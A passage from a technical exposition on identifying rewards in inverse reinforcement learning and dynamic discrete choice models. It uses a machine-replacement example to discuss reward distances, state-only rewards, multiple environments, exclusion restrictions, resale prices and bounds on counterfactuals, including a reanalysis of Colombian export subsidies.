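which is van der Laan and colleagues' rule with g at zero. After dividing out the scale, a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance also guarantees that an agent trained on one reward loses little when judged by the other, and a large one guarantees that some policy choice would lose a lot.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, Skalse and colleagues used a uniformly random ν, which in effect applies the sum-to-zero rule. Their distance correlated at 0.856 with the actual loss from optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. It is harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero.

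The STARC distance between any two rows of the table above is zero. This means that they rank policies the same way for the original machine, but they may not be equally good guesses at what the owner wants. Skalse and colleagues recommend recalculating the distance with the new transitions when the environment changes. With the sturdier machine's transitions, the version with replacing at zero is 0.13 from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, though the analyst can calculate this only if the true reward is known.

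The canonical numbers are convenient in proofs and aren't meant to describe the agent. Skalse and Abate use the reward with the smallest sum of squares as their standard. In the machine example, this reward is −0.19 for keeping a new machine, 1.38 for keeping an old one, −0.88 for replacing a new one, and −0.31 for replacing an old one. The negative value for keeping a new machine doesn't mean that the owner dislikes new machines. EPIC and STARC also ignore the scale of the reward, which can be inferred from choices when the size of the shocks is fixed.

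### Rewards that depend only on the state

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state also narrows the class of rewards, but often no state-only reward fits the choice probabilities. Every rule in the table, by contrast, has a solution whenever those probabilities are all positive.

If every action in a state yields r(s), the choice probabilities must satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β(E[V(s') | s,a] − E[V(s') | s,b])

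for some function V. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the data if and only if a system of equations like this has a solution. There are (A − 1)X independent equations but only X − 1 useful unknowns, because adding a constant to V changes nothing. The assumption therefore puts at least (A − 2)X + 1 restrictions on behaviour. With two actions that can be a single restriction, but with 32 states and four actions it is at least 65 restrictions on 96 free probabilities.

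The original owner violates the one restriction that applies to the machine, that the log-odds of keeping it must be equal at both ages. An analyst who chose the best-fitting state-only reward would predict replacement in 4.9% of periods at either age, instead of the owner's 11.6% and 4.6%. This reward would have to be 3.28 higher for an old machine than for a new one to explain why the owner so rarely buys a new machine.

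In simulations, the method that does best is the one whose assumption the researchers built in. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with a state-only reward did best in Geng and colleagues' test, where the true reward was meant to depend only on the state. In a comparison in the GenPQR paper, where the true reward also depended on the action and the anchor was correct, the state-only reward had a correlation of −0.01 with the true reward, compared with 0.81 for GenPQR's best version.

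Data that pass the test still do not prove the assumption. The second owner, who gets 1 from having a new machine, makes the same choices as a third owner, who gets 0.9 from each replacement and nothing else. Both keep a machine of either age 28.9% of the time. If the sturdier machine became available, the second owner would keep new machines 37.2% of the time and old ones 26.0%. The third owner's choices would not change, because that owner gets no reward from having a machine that stays new.

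## Evidence that can take the place of a normalization

More records of the same owner with the same machine cannot show whether replacing it yields zero reward, because whatever replacing yields at each age, some pair of rewards for keeping the machine reproduces the observed choices exactly.

A change in the owner's circumstances doesn't necessarily help either. If the government starts paying 1 per replacement, every reward in the equivalence class predicts the same response, so the analyst cannot use the response to distinguish between them. The analyst can only use it to test other parts of the model, such as the assumed shocks. To learn about the normalization, the analyst needs a change for which the normalized models predict different responses, or evidence other than choices.

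### The same owner with two machines

Introducing the sturdier machine, which stays new for a second period half the time, is such a change. Suppose the rewards stay the same and the analyst observes the owner's new keep probabilities, 0.897 and 0.912.

A reward that fits both sets of choices must differ from the true one by a shaping term under each transition law. So there must be potentials Φ and Φ̃ with

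(I − βP_a)Φ = (I − βP̃_a)Φ̃ for both actions

Replacing the machine has the same transitions under both laws, so its equation gives Φ̃ = Φ. The equation for keeping a new machine then becomes 0.9Φ(old) = 0.45Φ(new) + 0.45Φ(old), which holds only if Φ(new) = Φ(old). The potential is therefore constant and adds the same number to all four rewards.

The analyst can now check the zero-reward assumption. With the reward for replacing set to zero, the original choices give rewards for keeping of 1.2 and 2.2, and the later choices give 2.1 and 2.2. If replacing yielded zero, these would be the owner's actual rewards, and the first could not have risen from 1.2 to 2.1.

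The size of the rise also shows how far off the assumption is. Half the time, the machine now stays new instead of becoming old, which adds 0.45 times the gap in the reference value V^J between the two ages. A rise of 0.9 therefore means the gap is 2. Since replacing leads to a new machine from either age, replacing a new machine must yield 2 more than replacing an old one. If replacing a new machine yields c, then replacing an old one yields c − 2, keeping a new one yields c + 3, and keeping an old one yields c + 2. In the owner's actual rewards, c = −2.

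Choices cannot determine c, but the response to a 10% cut in the replacement cost still depends on it. Cao and colleagues point out that determining this last number requires directly observing a reward or a value in at least one state.

### How different the environments must be

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation above can hold for every action only when at least one of the two potentials is constant. They prove that if two agents in such environments are assumed to have the same rewards, either their choices identify those rewards up to a constant, or no single reward fits both agents and the assumption was wrong.

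Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this definition into a calculation. For each action, they write I − βP_a and I − β̃P̃_a side by side, then stack the results for all actions into one matrix with 2X columns. The rewards are identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2X − 1, which is one less than the number of columns because the constant remains undetermined. For the two machines, the matrix is four by four and has the required rank of 3. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35.

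Observing two agents in the same environment can be enough to fix the potential up to a constant, if they discount the future differently. An owner who ignored the future would have log-odds of 3 and 4 for keeping the machine, which are the actual differences between the rewards. The patient owner's log-odds are 2.03 and 3.03, both 0.97 lower. That gap is 0.9 times the extra value of a new machine, so the extra value must be 1.08, and this determines the potential up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues show that the method works whenever only constant potentials have the same expected value under every action. The analyst must know both discount factors and must believe that people who differ in patience otherwise want the same things.

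Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes something nobody can influence, the reward cannot be fully identified, however many agents the analyst observes. The season is one such feature in the earlier example of an extra reward in winter.

They therefore also give the condition for predicting behaviour in a third environment from two observed ones. Every change to the reward that both observed environments allow must also be a shaping term in the third. In a simulated grid where wind pushes the agent, observing experts under four wind distributions was enough to predict behaviour under any other, although the reward was never fully identified. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two levels of volatility in productivity gave a rank of 552 instead of the 799 needed for identification, but the condition for predicting behaviour at a third, much higher volatility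 still held.

A matrix can have the right rank and still be nearly useless with real data. Suppose the sturdier machine stayed new only 5% of the time. The inferred reward for keeping a new machine would then rise by 0.09 instead of 0.9, and the analyst would have to divide that rise by 0.045 to find the gap in V^J, which would multiply any sampling error in the rise by about 22. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how close the matrix is to losing another rank, and Rolland and colleagues give a margin that allows for errors in the estimated transitions.

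Recent work studies which environments to observe. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments, where a reward taught in one works in both but a reward taught in the other may fail in the first. Villin and colleagues assume that demonstrations are expensive and that the analyst can choose only from a fixed list of transition laws. They give algorithms for choosing the next law to observe, with guarantees on how many demonstrations are enough.

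### If the rewards change too

Using this evidence means assuming that no reward changes between environments, instead of assuming the reward of one action. That is often easier to believe, but it may be wrong if a new machine differs from the old one in more than durability.

The owner's two sets of choices contain four probabilities, and the rewards have three identified dimensions, which leaves one check. If the reward for replacing is set to zero, the inferred reward for keeping an old machine should be 2.2 in both sets. If the sturdier machine cost 0.5 more at either age, the second estimate would be 2.7, and the analyst would know that something else had changed.

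This check would not detect a change in what a new machine earns. If the sturdier model is also slower, so that keeping a new one yields 0.1 instead of 1, the two estimates for keeping an old machine still agree at 2.2. The estimate for keeping a new one stays at 1.2, because the lower earnings exactly cancel the benefit of durability. The analyst would conclude that replacing costs the same at both ages, and the false zero would pass the check.

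Different people observed in different environments may also have different tastes. Rolland and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by following one agent while the environment changes. However, the agent's tastes may still change over time, and the agent has to know about the change in the environment and adapt to it.

### Variables that affect only the future

A single set of records can contain the same kind of comparison. Suppose machines wear out more slowly in dry places, and the climate affects nothing else. Owners in dry and damp places have the same rewards but face different transition laws, so the calculation for the two machines applies unchanged. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction, because it excludes a variable from the reward. It fails if the climate also affects what a machine earns, or if people who like new machines tend to live in dry places.

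An exclusion restriction on something other than the reward may provide no information about the reference action's utility. For example, Magnac and Thesmar identify the discount factor with a restriction on the value of taking action a now and the reference action J next period, relative to taking J in both periods. Once the discount factor is known, this relative value is the same for every reward in the equivalence class, so the restriction cannot test whether J yields zero utility.

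*Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Schiraldi and Levy, 2020) uses changes in the available actions instead. For example, a dealer might sometimes refuse to sell to owners who have bought several machines recently. Two owners with machines of the same age but different past purchases get the same rewards now, but have different chances of being able to replace their machines next period. If they choose differently today, it must be because of this difference in their future options.

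The method compares the log-odds of the two owners. The current rewards cancel, leaving the discount factor times a quantity that the analyst can calculate from the choice probabilities, so the discount factor is the only unknown. The available actions must depend on at least two past choices. If only the latest choice mattered, its effect on future availability would look like part of its reward, and an agent who ignored the future could behave identically.

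Schiraldi and Levy also claim that this variation identifies all the rewards up to a single constant, but this cannot be right if there is more than one state and the history affects only which actions are available. Shaping with a potential Φ(s) lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, whichever actions the dealer allows. The shaped rewards still don't depend on past purchases, and they lead to the same choices from every set of available actions. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, just as banning an action leaves equivalent rewards equivalent. In their proof, Schiraldi and Levy say that the system of equations leaves only a constant undetermined, but every shaping term also solves the system.

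The result for the discount factor holds despite this objection. It relies on rewards that don't depend on past purchases, so it would fail if owners who replace often come to enjoy new machines more. Frequent buyers may also have liked replacing from the start, in which case their history reflects a taste the analyst hasn't recorded.

### Prices

Market prices can provide information about rewards that choices alone do not. In *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, Kalouptsidi (2014) uses sales of second-hand ships to estimate the value function directly, without assuming a formula for it. This method relies on buyers paying what a ship is worth, including all its future profit.

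In the machine example, suppose the analyst knows from resale prices that a new machine is worth 1.547 and an old one 0.471. As in the section on reference actions, the analyst can recover each reward by taking the value of the current state, adding the logarithm of the choice probability, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state. The reward for keeping a new machine is then 1.547 − 0.123 − 0.9 × 0.471 = 1, which is correct, as are the other three rewards calculated this way. No constant is left undetermined, because the prices determine the level of V as well as the difference between states.

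A recorded scrap or trade-in price measures the reward of one action, so the analyst can use it as the reference reward in place of zero. The price must cover everything the action involves. A dealer's invoice, for instance, omits the work lost while the new machine is being installed.

Using resale prices requires a stronger assumption, also made in the farmland study, that the price equals the value to the owner. Buyers may offer less for old machines because they suspect hidden faults. If this lowered the price of an old machine by 0.5, the analyst would infer that keeping a new machine yields 1.45 instead of 1, and that replacing an old one yields −4.5 instead of −4. The analyst also has to convert money into units of the shocks, as with a subsidy.

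### Reporting a range

Some predictions need none of this evidence. Van der Laan and colleagues re-examined two older studies, one of work and doctor visits and one of contraception. Without a normalization, they estimated how the agent's value would change if one action were no longer available.

When a prediction depends on the normalization, the analyst can make weaker assumptions instead and report every answer they allow. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) shows how. The method starts with all the rewards that fit the choices and keeps those that satisfy believable restrictions, such as costs that are never negative. A computer then searches the remaining rewards for the largest and smallest values of the predicted quantity. If that quantity is a single number that varies continuously with the rewards,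 every value in between is possible too.

The 10% cut in the machine's replacement cost is a small example. If replacing a new machine yields a reward of p and replacing an old one yields q, the owner's choices imply that keeping the machine yields 1.2 + 1.9p − 0.9q when it is new and 2.2 + 0.9p + 0.1q when it is old. Without further assumptions, the cut could have any effect.

If the analyst assumes that replacing never yields a positive reward, that keeping never yields a negative one, and that keeping a new machine yields at least as much as keeping an old one, the possible pairs (p, q) form a triangle with corners at (0, −1), (0, −22) and (−2.1, −3.1). The original owner replaces 4.6% of old machines. The rewards in the triangle predict that this rate will rise to between 5.0% and 25.4% after the cut, and the true figure is 6.7%. The analyst therefore knows that the rate rises but not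 much about how far. Adding the assumption that replacing an old machine costs at most three times as much as replacing a new one narrows the range to between 5.3% and 7.6%.

These assumptions also rule out the model that sets the utility of replacing to zero, because in that model keeping an old machine is better than keeping a new one. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same kind of conflict in a simulated market, where setting the scrap value to zero contradicts their mild restrictions on costs and profits.

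Each independent equality removes one dimension from the set of possible rewards, while inequalities rule out some rewards without reducing the set's dimension. If the policy changes only k rewards, the possible predictions have at most k dimensions, however many states there are.

### Export subsidies in Colombia

Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply the method to a 2007 study by Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout of how subsidies affect exports. The data cover 64 Colombian makers of knitted fabric from 1981 to 1991. Das, Roberts and Tybout set scrap values to zero and held entry and fixed costs constant across market conditions. They found that subsidising export revenue produced the most exports per peso of government spending, followed by subsidising fixed costs and then entry costs.

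The reanalysis adds its restrictions in three stages. At first, entry and fixed costs only have to be non-negative. The second stage requires that profits rise with demand, and that entering costs at least one period's profit but no more than a firm could expect to earn by exporting forever. The last stage makes the scrap value the same in all market conditions, though not necessarily zero. The table gives the estimated gain in export revenue per peso spent:

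| Subsidy | Non-negative costs | Limits on profits and entry costs added | Constant scrap value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Fixed costs | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 |
| Entry costs | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate throughout because it changes a known quantity by a known amount. After the second stage it is clearly the best of the three, but the ranges for the other two still overlap. Entry subsidies can be ranked last only by assuming that the scrap value is constant. If scrap values were higher when export revenue is low, an entry subsidy would encourage firms to leave in bad times and return in good ones, and the government would get more exports for its money.

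The ranges in the table leave out sampling error in the estimated choice probabilities. To account for it, Kalouptsidi and colleagues test each possible answer by measuring how far the estimated probabilities are from fitting any reward that would produce that answer. They compare that distance with the distances in 1,000 random subsamples of 16 firms, because the usual bootstrap can give misleading results for sets with corners. With all the restrictions, the 90% confidence interval still runs from 5.0 to 13.6 for entry subsidies, and from 11.0 to 13.7 for fixed-cost subsidies. With only 64 firms, sampling error contributes far more to the uncertainty about entry subsidies than the remaining freedom in the rewards does.

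In every column, the reward also remains zero for a firm that neither exported last year nor exports this year, although its domestic profits could well vary with market conditions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues kept this assumption from the original study because the data were too limited to relax it.
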